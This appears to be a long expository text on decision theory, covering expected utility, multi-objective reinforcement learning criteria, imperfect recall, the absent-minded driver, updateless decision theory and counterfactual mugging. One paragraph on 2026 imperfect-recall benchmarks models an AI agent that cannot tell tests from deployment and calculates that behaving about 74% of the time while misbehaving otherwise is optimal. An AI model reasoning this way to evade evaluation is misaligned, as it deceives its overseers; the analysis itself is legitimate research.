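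Randomizing can also help against an opponent who would exploit a predictable choice, as in poker, but an opponent who responds to the policy can't be modeled as a chance point with fixed probabilities.

Ortega and Lee discuss a different reason to randomize. Their decision-maker can't afford to evaluate every option, so she starts with a default probability p₀ for each one and pays a cost for moving away from the defaults. She chooses her probabilities p to maximize

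Σ p(x) U(x) − (1/β) Σ p(x) log [p(x)/p₀(x)],

where β is a positive number that controls how cheaply she can depart from the defaults. The best p(x) is proportional to p₀(x) times e raised to the power βU(x), so she gives better options higher probabilities without ruling out worse ones.

Suppose the walker applies this rule to her four policies, with equal defaults and β = 1. She follows the forecast with a probability of about 71 per cent. If we replace u with 2u + 5 and keep β at 1, the probability rises to about 94 per cent. The 5 cancels out, but doubling the utilities makes the penalty for departing from the defaults relatively smaller. We have to halve β to restore the original behaviour. A value of β is therefore meaningful only if we know the unit of utility, whereas the ranking by expected utility doesn't depend on the unit.

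### The utility of an average

The expected utility of a policy is the average utility of its outcomes, which is easily confused with the utility of its average outcome. Multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which agents are trained to pursue several goals at once, has a term for each. An agent collects a separate total for each goal, called a return, and a utility function u turns the list of returns, G, into one number. Under expected scalarised returns, the agent maximizes E[u(G)], which is expected utility with the returns as the outcome. Under scalarised expected returns, it maximizes u(E[G]). *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) explains that the decision-maker in this second case calculates the expected value of each lottery before applying the utility function.

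*AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which the two criteria disagree. An agent chooses among three actions, with returns of (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9). The two numbers could be rides given to two groups of passengers. Utility is the sum of the logarithms of the two numbers, so it favours balance.

| Policy | Expected utility | Utility of the expected returns |
|---|---|---|
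| (9, 1) for certain | log 9 | log 9 |
| (4, 4) for certain | log 16 | log 16 |
| (1, 9) for certain | log 9 | log 9 |
| Coin toss between (9, 1) and (1, 9) | log 9 | log 25 |

Expected utility ranks (4, 4) first. The other criterion, u(E[G]), ranks the coin toss first because its average return is (5, 5), although no single run produces (5, 5). Under this criterion, a random policy beats every pure one. The argument about weighted averages doesn't apply here, because u(E[G]) is not a weighted average of the pure policies' scores.

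If we treat the returns of a single run as the outcome, someone who ranks policies by u(E[G]) violates the independence condition from the previous section. She is indifferent between (9, 1) and (1, 9), so independence requires her to be indifferent between either one and a coin toss between them, but she prefers the coin toss.

She may still be reasonable if she cares about results over many runs. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) recommends expected scalarised returns when the user's utility comes from a single run of the policy, and the other criterion when it comes from results over many runs. *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Rodriguez-Soto, 2026) contrasts a patient who will undergo a treatment once with a commuter who wants a low average travel time over many months.

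We can describe the commuter's case with ordinary expected utility by treating the whole series of runs as one outcome. Suppose the agent in the passenger example acts twice, and utility depends on the average of the two returns. If it tosses a fresh coin each time to choose between (9, 1) and (1, 9), it has a half chance of averaging (5, 5) and a half chance of getting the same return twice, so its expected utility is ½ log 25 + ½ log 9 = log 15. This is slightly worse than choosing (4, 4) twice. With three runs, the expected utility of tossing coins rises to about log 18.3, and it approaches log 25 as the number of runs grows. But the agent can get log 25 in just two runs without randomizing, by choosing (9, 1) once and (1, 9) once, so a pure policy over the whole series is again the best.

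Sometimes utility depends on both single events and long-run totals. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, consider an employer who assigns three workers to three tasks involving toxic substances. A large dose can injure a worker within a day, a moderate total over a month, and a small average dose over years. They argue that each existing criterion handles one of these timescales, while a responsible employer has to consider all three. In principle, one utility function could count all three kinds of harm if each outcome recorded every dose each worker receives. That function would define what the employer should maximize, but it wouldn't provide the practical methods that Mertens and colleagues want.

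The two criteria agree whenever utility is linear in the returns, that is, a weighted sum of them, possibly plus a constant. This is a substantive assumption about preferences, since it implies, for example, that a tenth ride for one group is worth as much as its first. Replacing u with au + b adds no such assumption and leaves the ranking unchanged under either criterion.

Under scalarised expected returns, any change that keeps the values of u in the same order leaves the ranking unchanged, whereas expected utility also requires the gaps between those values to be meaningful. In an example adapted from Rodriguez-Soto, with a single kind of reward, an agent chooses between a certain 19 and an even chance of 30 or 10. If utility equals the reward, both criteria favour the gamble, by 20 to 19. If utility is instead an increasing function that assigns 10 to a reward of 10, 181 to 19, 200 to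 20 and 300 to 30, scalarised expected returns still favour the gamble, because its average reward of 20 has a utility of 200, compared with 181 for the certain 19. But the gamble's expected utility is now 155, so expected utility favours the certain 19.

### When a best policy exists

In a finite tree, some policy always has the highest expected utility, because there are finitely many pure policies and no mixture of them does better than the best one. Rodriguez-Soto studies when this also holds for Markov decision processes with several kinds of reward. In these processes, an agent moves among finitely many states, possibly forever, and rewards count for less the later they arrive.

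Under scalarised expected returns, a best policy from any given starting state exists if the utility function is continuous (has no jumps). This is because the average returns that policies can achieve form a closed and bounded set, and a continuous function always has a maximum on such a set. If the utility function has jumps, there may be no best policy, even when the agent acts only once. Suppose the agent chooses between (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the utility of (x, y) is x/2 + y, plus a bonus of 1 if x is above zero. If it chooses (1, 0) with a small probability p, its score is 2 − p/2. Reducing p raises the score until p reaches 0, where the agent loses the bonus and the score falls to 1. Under expected utility, the best policy in this example is always to choose (1, 0), which is worth 1.5, while (0, 1) is worth 1.

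Expected utility can run into the same difficulty when the agent acts forever. In another of Rodriguez-Soto's examples, the agent chooses between the rewards (1, 0) and (0, 1000) at every step, and each step counts for a tenth as much as the one before. Utility is the sum of the two totals if both are positive, and negative otherwise. The agent therefore has to choose (1, 0) at least once, but the longer it waits, the less utility it loses by doing so. Choosing (1, 0) only at the first step gives a utility of about 112.1, only at the second 1,011.21, and only at the third 1,101.12. Waiting one more step is always better, but never choosing (1, 0) gives a negative utility.

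Rodriguez-Soto also claims that for expected utility, as for the other criterion, continuity guarantees an optimal policy that is stationary, meaning that the agent's choice depends only on its current state. The proof assumes without proof that any return that can occur under some policy can also occur under a stationary one. The claim fails even if we grant this assumption. Kim and colleagues show why by giving their agent a return of (2, 0) before it chooses. The best action is then (1, 9) instead of (4, 4), because the agent already has something for the first group.

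To turn this into a counterexample, suppose a coin toss gives the agent either nothing or (2, 0) before it reaches the same state, and let utility be the product of the two totals, which is continuous. If the agent remembers the toss, it should choose (4, 4) after getting nothing, for a utility of 16, and (1, 9) after getting (2, 0), for a utility of 27. This gives an expected utility of 21.5. A stationary policy has to treat the two cases alike, and the best one always chooses (4, 4), for an expected utility of 20. A stationary policy that chooses at random can still produce every possible return, so the assumption holds in this example, but expected utility also depends on how probable each return is.

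A best policy does exist in this example, but following it requires memory. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, suggest adding the rewards received so far to the description of the state. In a decision tree, the two results of the coin toss already lead to different choice points, which an agent that remembers the toss can tell apart.

Leaving out earlier rewards can also make a good policy look inconsistent. In a third example from Rodriguez-Soto, an agent receives (1, 0) and then chooses between (0, 6) and (4, 4), with utility equal to the sum of the squares of the two totals. If we count from the start, the totals are (1, 6) and (5, 4), so (4, 4) is better by 41 to 37. If we count only what comes after the first reward, (0, 6) is better by 36 to 32, so no single policy is best from both states. But the first reward is part of the outcome even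 after the agent has received it. If we include it at the second step, (4, 4) is again better by 41 to 37.

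## When choosing a policy agrees with choosing act by act

The walker can choose one of her four policies at breakfast, or she can wait for the forecast and then take whichever action has the higher expected utility given it. After a "wet" forecast the chance of rain is 0.8, so leaving the umbrella is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 and taking it is worth 6. After a "dry" forecast, leaving it is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and taking it is still worth 6. So she takes the umbrella after "wet" and leaves it after "dry", as she would under the best policy, "follow the forecast".

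Choosing a policy agrees with choosing act by act whenever four conditions hold. The decision-maker has perfect recall. She updates by Bayes' rule, so in each situation she uses her initial probabilities, conditional on being in that situation. She keeps the same utility function throughout. The chances she faces do not depend on which policy she has adopted. Under these conditions, a best policy picks a best action in every situation that it reaches with positive probability.

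### Why they agree

We can start with problems in which she chooses only once, in whichever situation arises. If we group the end points of the tree by situation, the expected utility of a policy becomes

EU(π) = Σ P(s) E[u | s, π(s)].

The sum runs over situations. P(s) is the probability that s arises, and E[u | s, π(s)] is the expected utility, given s, of the action that the policy assigns to s. For "follow the forecast" the sum is 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 9 = 7.8, as before.

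Each term contains the action for only one situation, and P(s) is the same for every policy, so we maximize the sum by maximizing each term, which is what act-by-act choice does. Choosing a worse action in s lowers a policy's expected utility by P(s) times the difference. "Never take" gives up 4 after a "wet" forecast, which lowers its expected utility by 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, and "always take" gives up 3 after a "dry" one, which lowers its expected utility by 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. Subtracting these from 7.8 gives the 6.2 and 6 found earlier. If P(s) is zero, a bad action in s doesn't lower expected utility, so a best policy may include a bad action for a situation that never arises.

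Without these conditions, the agreement can fail. If the walker heard the forecast but kept using her overall chance of rain, 0.38, she would leave the umbrella behind every morning, because leaving it would have an expected utility of 6.2, compared with 6 for carrying it. If hearing "wet" changed her tastes so that carrying an umbrella was worth only 1 to her, she would leave it behind on hearing "wet", although her plan was to carry it. And if somebody predicted her policy and acted on the prediction, P(s) could vary with π.

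Economists call this agreement between plans and later choices dynamic consistency. Faria (2016), in *Time, Hope, and Independence*, describes it as choosing tomorrow what you would choose today if you had to make tomorrow's choice now. Dynamic consistency and the other conditions that decision theorists usually impose on choices over time together imply the independence condition on preferences. Someone who ranks lotteries by a rule that violates independence therefore has to give up dynamic consistency or at least one of the other conditions.

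### Longer problems

When one choice leads to another, we can solve the problem backwards, starting with the last choice. Suppose the walker must first decide whether to listen to the forecast, and listening makes her late, which lowers the utility of every outcome by 1. After "wet" she should take the umbrella, for an expected utility of 5, and after "dry" she should leave it, for 8. Listening therefore has expected utility 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 8 = 6.8. If she doesn't listen, her better action is to leave the umbrella, which has expected utility 6.2, so she should listen.

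This method, backward induction, took four comparisons, one for each situation, although she has sixteen policies. With thirty situations of two actions each, there would be more than a billion policies but still only thirty comparisons.

Backward induction depends on perfect recall. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, define a decision-maker's experience at a choice point as the sequence of situations she has faced and actions she has taken to get there. She has perfect recall if her experience is the same at any two choice points in the same situation.

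The probability of reaching a choice point is a product of chance probabilities and the probabilities of her own earlier actions. With perfect recall, her own actions contribute the same factor at every point in a situation, so that factor cancels when she conditions on being there. Her beliefs in a situation therefore don't depend on which policy brought her to it. Perfect recall also means that any situation that can come after s can be reached only through s, so she can revise her plan from s onwards without changing what she does elsewhere.

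Suppose a policy reaches s with positive probability, and a better continuation is available from there. Switching to it raises the policy's expected utility by the probability of reaching s times the improvement, so the policy was not the best. Conversely, suppose a policy's continuation is a best one in every situation it reaches. These situations include the first ones she can face. She can't influence their probabilities, and everything she can influence comes after one of them, so the policy is best overall.

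The word "continuation" matters. Suppose her policy is "don't listen, and leave the umbrella; but if I do listen, defy the forecast". Because she would defy the forecast, listening is worth only 4.4 − 1 = 3.4, so she is better off not listening. No change to a single action would help in the two situations she actually reaches, yet the policy is worth 6.2 when one worth 6.8 was available. Backward induction avoids this problem because it corrects the instructions for later situations before using them to evaluate the earlier choice.

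### Rescaling one situation

Suppose we multiply the walker's utilities by 10 when the forecast is "wet" and leave them unchanged when it is "dry". After "wet", taking the umbrella is now worth 60 and leaving it 20, so she still takes it. Her choice after "dry" is also the same, and so is her best policy, but the rest of the policy ranking is different.

| Policy | EU on a common scale | EU with "wet" utilities × 10 |
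|---|---|---|
| Follow the forecast | 7.8 | 29.4 |
| Never take | 6.2 | 13.4 |
| Always take | 6 | 27.6 |
| Defy the forecast | 4.4 | 11.6 |

"Always take" now ranks well above "never take". If she never hears the forecast, these are her only two policies, so the change of scale makes her carry an umbrella she would have left at home. Before the change, "always take" gains 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 over "never take" on "wet" mornings and loses 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 on "dry" ones, so a much smaller factor on the "wet" side, anything above 1.125, would also have reversed the order.

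In general, if we replace u with a(s)u + b(s), using a different positive a(s) and a different b(s) in each situation, the expected utility of a policy in a one-choice problem becomes

Σ P(s) a(s) E[u | s, π(s)] + Σ P(s) b(s).

The second sum is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The factors a(s) have the same effect on the ranking as changing the probabilities. Multiplying by 10 after "wet" changes the weights of the two forecasts from 0.4 and 0.6 to 4 and 0.6, so the new ranking is that of a walker who expects a "wet" forecast on about 87 per cent of mornings.

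The added constants can also lead her to choose wrongly when her earlier actions affect which situation arises. In the example where listening makes her late, adding 2 to every utility in the situation where she sets out without a forecast doesn't change her choice there. But it raises the apparent value of not listening to 8.2, against 6.8 for listening, so she wrongly chooses not to listen. Comparing policies requires a common scale for all situations, even though choosing an act within one situation requires only that situation's scale.

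### Preferences that ignore the past

*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) shows what happens to that common scale if an agent's preferences about the future never depend on what has already happened. The agent moves from state to state, and an outcome is its whole finite history. The paper adds memorylessness to the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. Memorylessness means that if two lotteries L and M over what follows both start from the agent's current state, the agent prefers L to M after a given past exactly when it prefers L to M with no past.

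Let t be a single step from one state to the next, and write t·L for the step t followed by the lottery L. We can rank continuations by their own utility, u(L), or by the utility of the whole history, u(t·L). Both are expected utilities, and memorylessness implies that they rank the continuations in the same way. But two utility functions that represent the same preferences over lotteries can differ only by a positive affine transformation. So there must be a number r(t) and a positive number m(t) such that

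u(t·L) = r(t) + m(t)u(L).

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh treat an empty history as the same outcome in every state and give it a utility of 0. r(t) is then the utility of taking the step and stopping. Applying the equation repeatedly gives a three-step history a utility of r₁ + m₁r₂ + m₁m₂r₃. Each step adds its reward r and multiplies the utility of everything after it by m.

Suppose a woman has dinner and then goes to a concert. A good dinner has a reward of 5 and doubles the value of the concert, while a bad dinner has a reward of 1 and doesn't change the concert's value. A violin recital is worth 3 and a piano recital 2. She prefers the violin after either dinner, so her preferences are memoryless, but choosing it over the piano adds 2 to the value of her evening after a good dinner and only 1 after a bad one.

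The numbers r(t) and m(t) play the same roles as b(s) and a(s) did in the walker's case. We chose the walker's factor of 10 arbitrarily, but the woman's multiplier of 2 is a fact about her preferences, which we could discover by asking her about the right gambles. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether she goes out or stays at home. Before the toss, she can arrange one of two improvements: the violin instead of the piano if she goes out, or a better film, worth an extra 1.5, if she stays in. She picks the violin if the dinner is going to be good and the film if it is going to be bad.

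To get a plain sum of rewards, with every multiplier equal to 1, we have to rule out such preferences. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh rule them out with a stronger condition, additivity. It applies to pairs of lotteries in which the agent follows a given past with probability p and does something else otherwise. Changing that past must never reverse the preference between the two lotteries, even when the "something else" differs between them.

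The proof takes one coin toss. Let τ be a continuation whose utility isn't 0. An even chance of τ or nothing is the same lottery as an even chance of nothing or τ. Now put the step t before the first item of each. Additivity requires the agent to remain indifferent, so

½[r(t) + m(t)u(τ)] + ½ × 0 = ½r(t) + ½u(τ),

and m(t) must be 1. If every continuation after t has a utility of 0, the multiplier makes no difference and we can set it to 1 anyway.

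Many models of sequential choice assume a sum of rewards, and therefore additivity. This is stronger than memorylessness, the assumption that the past doesn't matter. Multiplying rewards by a constant 0.9 for each step of delay, so that later rewards count for less, satisfies memorylessness but violates additivity. However, one can often get the same effect by supposing that the process has a 10 per cent chance of ending at each step.

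Given memorylessness, an agent can choose well act by act without a record of the past. After any history, its total utility is a constant plus a positive multiple of the utility of what follows, so the best continuation depends only on the current state. If every policy has a well-defined value, some best policy therefore also depends only on the current state. The agent in the last section that chose between (4, 4) and (1, 9) had to remember its earlier returns because its preference between the two depended on them.

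### Forgetting

Choosing act by act can miss the best policy when someone forgets a past act that he needs to know about. Suppose a man puts his passport in either the desk or the safe, and a month later he has forgotten which and has time to look in only one. Finding the passport is worth 10 if it was in the safe and 6 if it was in the desk, where it might get damaged. Not finding it is worth 0. If his policy is to put it in the desk and look there, he gets 6. Changing only where he puts it, or only where he looks, would get him 0, so each act is the best one given the other. But putting it in the safe and looking there is worth 10.

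With perfect recall, backward induction would have prevented this. Here it can't solve the last choice, where it has to begin, because the best place to look depends on where he put the passport, and he has to look in the same place wherever he put it. His beliefs when he looks depend on his policy, which can't happen with perfect recall.

Piccione and Rubinstein devised a stranger case, in which the decision-maker doesn't know whether he has already made the choice in front of him. A driver is planning his journey home along a highway with two exits. The first leads to a disastrous area, with a payoff of 0, the second leads home, for 4, and passing both leads to a night at a motel, for 1. The exits look identical and he is absent-minded, so when he reaches one he can't tell whether he has already passed the other. The two exits therefore count as one situation for him, and his policy must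 treat them alike.

If he always exits he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. He can do better by choosing at random at each exit. Let p be the probability that he continues. He reaches home with probability p(1 − p) and the motel with probability p², so his expected utility is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The slope of this curve is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3. His best policy is therefore to continue with probability 2/3 and exit with probability 1/3, and it is worth 8/3 − 4/3 = 4/3. He needs to make a fresh random choice at each exit, because tossing one coin in the bar to decide between always exiting and always continuing can't give him more than 1.

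Now he reaches an exit and reconsiders. On his policy he always comes to the first exit and comes to the second with probability 2/3. In three typical journeys he would meet the first exit three times and the second twice, so he gives a probability of 3/5 to being at the first. Suppose he thinks he can now choose a new p, for this exit and for any later one. If he is at the first exit, the new p is worth 4p − 3p². If he is at the second, it is worth p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 3p. The average is

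0.6(4p − 3p²) + 0.4(4 − 3p) = 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p²,

which is highest at p = 1/3. He appears to gain by continuing half as often as he had planned. If he reasons this way at every exit, though, he ends up following a policy with p = 1/3, which was worth only 1 when he was in the bar.

Piccione and Rubinstein found this paradoxical because his tastes haven't changed and he always knew that he would reach an exit. They calculate that the only policy that survives this kind of reconsideration is exiting with probability 5/9. Seen from the bar, that policy is worth 32/27, or about 1.19, which is less than 4/3. Changing the zero or unit of utility doesn't remove the conflict, because neither calculation's recommendation depends on the scale.

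### What the driver can change

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that the considerations at the bar and on the road differ, but that there is no inconsistency. On their view, a driver at one exit can decide only what to do there, so he should hold his behaviour at the other exit fixed at the planned 2/3.

If he exits now, he gets 0 if this is the first exit and 4 if it is the second, for an average of 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. If he continues and this is the first exit, he reaches the second and gets 4 with probability 1/3 or 1 with probability 2/3, which is worth 2. If he continues and this is the second exit, he gets 1. Continuing therefore averages 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. He is indifferent between the two actions, so he has no reason to abandon his plan.

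If the driver raises p slightly, his expected utility changes by the sum of the effects at the two exits, each weighted by his chance of reaching that exit. Continuing instead of exiting gains him 4 − 3p at the first exit, which he always reaches, and loses him 3 at the second, which he reaches with probability p. The total is 4 − 6p, the slope of the original curve. At the best policy the slope is zero, so his expected gain from changing one action must also be zero. Piccione and Rubinstein prove in general that every best policy passes this test.

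Judged from the bar, the other calculation goes wrong because it averages over exits instead of journeys. It counts a journey that reaches both exits twice and a journey that ends at the first exit once, which gives the better results extra weight. Even the planned policy therefore seems to be worth 1.6 on the road but only 4/3 in the bar. Grove and Halpern pointed out that the driver would consider 4/3 a fair price for giving up the game before he sets out but would refuse the same price at either exit.

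The shift happens even to someone with nothing to decide. In Aumann, Hart and Perry's *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997), a passenger rides in a car that can leave the road at either of two exits and takes each exit it reaches with probability 1/2. At the start, he gives probability 1/2 to leaving by the first exit. When the car reaches an exit and he can't tell which, he thinks it is the first with probability 2/3, so his probability of leaving by the first exit falls to 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3.

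In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), a response to their critics, Piccione and Rubinstein accept that a driver may control only his present action, but see no compelling reason to make this the only way of understanding the problem. They question why a driver who will face identical circumstances later should treat a change of mind now as no evidence about what he will do then. They also doubt that it is always reasonable to let him randomize. Without a random device, his best plan is to continue, which yields 1, but at an exit he gives each position a probability of 1/2, so exiting seems to be worth 2.

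The dispute is about how much of his own behaviour the driver controls at an exit, not which policy he should adopt in the bar. Piccione and Rubinstein call commitment to the best initial policy "obviously the normative rule of behavior". That seems right for ranking policies, because a driver who recalculates gets less utility on average than a driver with the same utility function who doesn't.

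### Good single actions and bad policies

Every best policy passes the test of Aumann, Hart and Perry, but some bad ones pass it too. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (Conitzer 2015) gives an example called Three Awakenings. A woman wakes on three successive days and presses Left or Right each time, with no memory of the other days. She gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if twice and $100 if three times.

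She assumes that she does the same thing on both of the other days. If she presses Left on those days, pressing Right today raises her payment from $200 to $300. If she presses Right on those days, pressing Right today raises it from $0 to $100. Right is better by $100 either way, so she presses it every day and gets $100, whereas pressing Left every day would have given her $200. If we let her randomize and count dollars as utility, her best policy is to press Right each day with a probability of about 0.15, which is worth about $221. Pressing Right every day passes the single-action test but is worth less than half as much.

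Nobody disputes that she should give each day a probability of 1/3, but she can't coordinate with herself. Conitzer shows that this problem disappears in what he calls additive games, in which each action contributes separately to the total and doesn't affect when she wakes or what she knows later. In these games, choosing act by act always gives the best policy, provided that she counts awakenings the way the driver counted exits.

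If she counts differently, she can lose money even in an additive game. In a case from Piccione and Rubinstein, a coin toss leads to either one visit or two visits that she can't tell apart. Suppose that on each visit she gives the one-visit branch a probability of 1/2, because the coin was fair. She will then accept a bet that pays $1.10 if she is on that branch and costs $1 if she isn't. But she makes the bet twice on the two-visit branch, so she gains $1.10 or loses $2 with equal probability, for an average loss of 45 cents. If she counts visits, she gives the one-visit branch a probability of 1/3 and refuses the bet.

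### How hard the best policy is to find

Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo showed in 1992 that, with perfect recall, a computer can find a best policy in time that grows polynomially with the size of the tree. With imperfect recall the problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for solving every case would also give fast methods for a huge family of problems that nobody has found a fast way to solve.

With imperfect recall, the expected utility of a policy is a polynomial in the probabilities that the policy gives to actions, like the driver's 4p − 3p². *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) shows that, conversely, for any polynomial in such probabilities, we can build a decision problem that has it as its expected utility. Finding the best policy is therefore as hard as finding the highest point of an arbitrary polynomial,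 which may have many separate peaks. The problem is NP-hard even with a single situation and a tree only three moves deep. It is also NP-hard for decision-makers who always know whether they have been in a situation before but forget other things, even if they have just two actions in each situation.

Finding a policy that passes the single-action test is easier than finding the best policy. At such a policy, no small change in the probabilities raises expected utility to a first approximation, so a computer can search for one by repeatedly adjusting the probabilities to increase expected utility. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *Imperfect-Recall Games* that this takes polynomial time if moderate precision is enough. Very high precision probably can't be reached in polynomial time in general, although the problem is still thought to be easier than finding the best policy.

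In 2026, Tewolde and colleagues published the first set of benchmarks for decisions under imperfect recall. In some of the problems, testers put an artificial agent through simulations that it can't distinguish from real use. Suppose such an agent always faces two tests and then deployment. It gets 0 if it misbehaves in a test, 10 if it passes both and then misbehaves, and 1 if it behaves throughout. If it behaves with probability c each time, its expected utility is c²[c + 10(1 − c)]. This is highest at c = 20/27, so the agent's best policy is to behave about 74% of the time, even though it would rather misbehave in deployment.

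Other problems resemble Battleship with a player who forgets every shot that missed. They model a system that must find suitable people, such as blood donors, and delete what it learned about everyone else. A third group consists of randomly generated trees.

Tewolde and colleagues ran eight methods on 61 problems, with a four-hour limit for most of them. Gurobi, a commercial program, searches for the best policy and stops only when it has proved that no policy is better. The other methods look for policies that pass the single-action test. Gradient descent takes small steps uphill, and AMSGrad is a version that adapts its steps. Regret matching sets each action's probability in proportion to how much better that action would have done so far than the probabilities actually used. The table gives results for five of the eight methods.

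| Method | Finished within the limits | Matched the best value any method found |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Gradient descent | 72.1% | 44.3% |
| AMSGrad | 98.4% | 60.7% |
| Regret matching | 83.6% | 70.5% |
| Regret matching+ (ignores negative totals) | 90.2% | 70.5% |

Gurobi failed on problems with more than about 20,000 points in the tree, or 100,000 for the simulation problems. Tewolde and colleagues emphasize that regret matching is often faster than gradient descent by orders of magnitude. Its advantage over AMSGrad is less clear, since AMSGrad finished more often but matched the best value on fewer problems. AMSGrad's results also use the best of 27 settings for each problem, while regret matching has no settings to adjust. On a Battleship-like problem with 2.2 million points, AMSGrad finished in 23 minutes with a policy worth 15.87, while regret matching took 2 hours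 and 22 minutes to find one worth 16.36.

In the cases Tewolde and colleagues report in detail where Gurobi finished, the uphill methods also found a best policy, usually in a second or less, but they can't be relied on to do so. On one random problem with 42,000 points, Gurobi ran out of time with a policy worth 0.69, while none of the other methods got above 0.65 and gradient descent got 0.55. Tewolde and colleagues also constructed a problem on which gradient descent and regret matching settle on a policy worse than the best one by as large a factor as we like.

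## When outcomes depend on the whole policy

Suppose someone makes a copy of you and numbers the two of you 1 and 2. Each of you sees your own number and chooses A or B without talking to the other. You each get $10 if you choose different letters and nothing if you choose the same one. Wei Dai, a writer on the online forum LessWrong, came up with this case in 2010 and found that a decision rule he had proposed the year before fails in it.

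Both copies reason in the same way, and we assume that both want to maximize the total payment. We can therefore treat them as one decision-maker with two situations, "my number is 1" and "my number is 2". Of her four policies, the two that give the same letter in both situations are worth 0, while "A on 1, B on 2" and "B on 1, A on 2" are each worth 20. The best policies are easy to identify, but a problem arises when each copy tries to work out its own half of a good policy separately.

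### Optimizing a response or a policy

Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, asked what decision procedure an artificial agent should run. He treated the world as a program that consults the procedure at various points, perhaps more than once, and he took an outcome to be a full history of how the program runs. McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives formal definitions of Dai's first rule, UDT1, and of the revised rule, UDT1.1. In our notation, UDT1 gives an action y in situation s the value

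V(s, y) = Σ M(z | s, y) u(z),

and the agent chooses the action with the highest value. M(z | s, y) is the probability that outcome z would come about if the procedure were to return y in s. It is not conditional on s having arisen, so outcomes in which the agent never faces s still count. That is why Dai's approach came to be called updateless decision theory.

To apply UDT1 to copy 1, we need to know what copy 2 would do if copy 1 answered A. If copy 2 would also answer A, then by symmetry it would answer B if copy 1 answered B, so both answers are worth 0. If copy 2 would give the opposite answer, both answers are worth 20. If copy 2 is equally likely to give either answer, both answers are worth 10. In every case, both copies are indifferent between A and B. Because they run the same procedure, they will probably break the tie in the same way, for example by choosing the first letter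 alphabetically, and get nothing.

We could avoid the tie by building into M the assumption that copy 1 answers A and copy 2 answers B, which would make each answer the best response to the other. But whoever supplied M would already have solved the problem, and a different M can make the agent settle on a bad policy. Suppose a woman sees the result of a coin toss and asks for either $10 or $20. She gets the money only if an accurate simulation of her, shown the opposite result, asks for the same amount. If M includes the assumption that the simulation asks for $10, then asking for $10 is worth 10 and asking for $20 is worth nothing. She therefore asks for $10 however the coin lands, although always asking for $20 is worth twice as much. The man who forgot where he had put his passport had a similar problem, but this woman has it without forgetting anything, because her payment depends on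 what she would have done if the coin had landed the other way.

UDT1.1 evaluates whole policies:

V(π) = Σ M(z | π) u(z).

The agent finds the policy π* with the highest value and then, in situation s, returns π*(s). A policy's value is its expected utility as defined earlier, with M supplying the probabilities P(z | π). As McAllister points out, the calculation doesn't depend on which situation has arisen, so the agent can do it once and look up the answer afterwards. The two copies still face a tie, but it is now between "A on 1, B on 2" and "B on 1, A on 2". If both break it the same way, they follow the same policy, so they give different answers and get their money.

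Neither rule explains where M comes from. Dai called its source a "mathematical intuition subroutine" and left its workings as an open problem. He also regarded maximizing expected utility as a placeholder until someone worked out how to handle uncertainty about mathematics.

### Counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a case with only one choice. Omega, an honest being that can predict your decisions, tells you that it tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay on tails. Your decision has no other consequences.

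Let utility be linear in money. A policy of paying has an expected utility of

½ × (−100) + ½ × 10,000 = 4,950,

and a policy of refusing has an expected utility of 0. Paying is therefore better ex ante, that is, before you learn how the coin landed. But once you know it landed tails, paying is worth −100 and refusing is worth 0, so if you choose act by act, you refuse.

You have perfect recall here, you update by Bayes' rule and your utilities stay the same. Of the four conditions under which choosing a policy agrees with choosing act by act, only the last one fails, because your policy affects what Omega does. If π(tails) is your response to the request, then

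EU(π) = ½ E[u | heads, π(tails)] + ½ E[u | tails, π(tails)].

In the walker's problem, each term contained only the action for its own situation, so she could maximize each term separately. Here your response to tails appears in both terms, and the response that is better in one is worse in the other.

Nesov rules out the easy ways to escape the conflict. You hear of the game only after the toss, so you couldn't have signed a contract beforehand to lose $1,000 unless you paid. You will never meet Omega again, so you can't gain by building a reputation. He also stipulates that the coin is deterministic, so no version of you in another branch of the universe receives the $10,000.

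Omega doesn't need to be a perfect predictor. If its prediction is right with probability r, paying is worth 5,000r − 50 and refusing is worth 5,000(1 − r), so paying is better ex ante whenever r is above 0.505.

The predictors you might have met matter more. A commenter on Nesov's post imagined "No-mega", which gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would refuse Omega. Suppose you meet No-mega with probability p and otherwise meet Omega. Paying Omega is then worth 4,950(1 − p) and refusing is worth 10,000p, so refusing is the better policy if p is above about 0.33. Someone who keeps to the best ex ante policy has to take No-mega into account even when she meets Omega.

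### Why both branches need the same scale

When we multiplied the walker's utilities by 10 on mornings with a "wet" forecast, her best policy stayed the same, although the ranking of the other policies changed. In the mugging, the best policy itself can change. Suppose we multiply all utilities in the tails branch by k and leave the heads branch as it was. Paying is now worth

½ × (−100k) + ½ × 10,000 = 5,000 − 50k,

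and refusing is still worth 0. The two policies tie when k is 100, and refusing is better for any larger k.

To find the right k, we have to ask about options that involve both branches, because neither branch alone determines it. Whatever k is, losing $100 is worse than losing nothing on tails, and winning $10,000 is better than winning nothing on heads, where you have no choice to make. We could ask, for example, how much you would need to win on heads to accept a loss of $1 on tails. If your utility is linear in money and the same in both branches, the answer is $1, so k is 1. If your answer is above $100, you should refuse Omega even ex ante.

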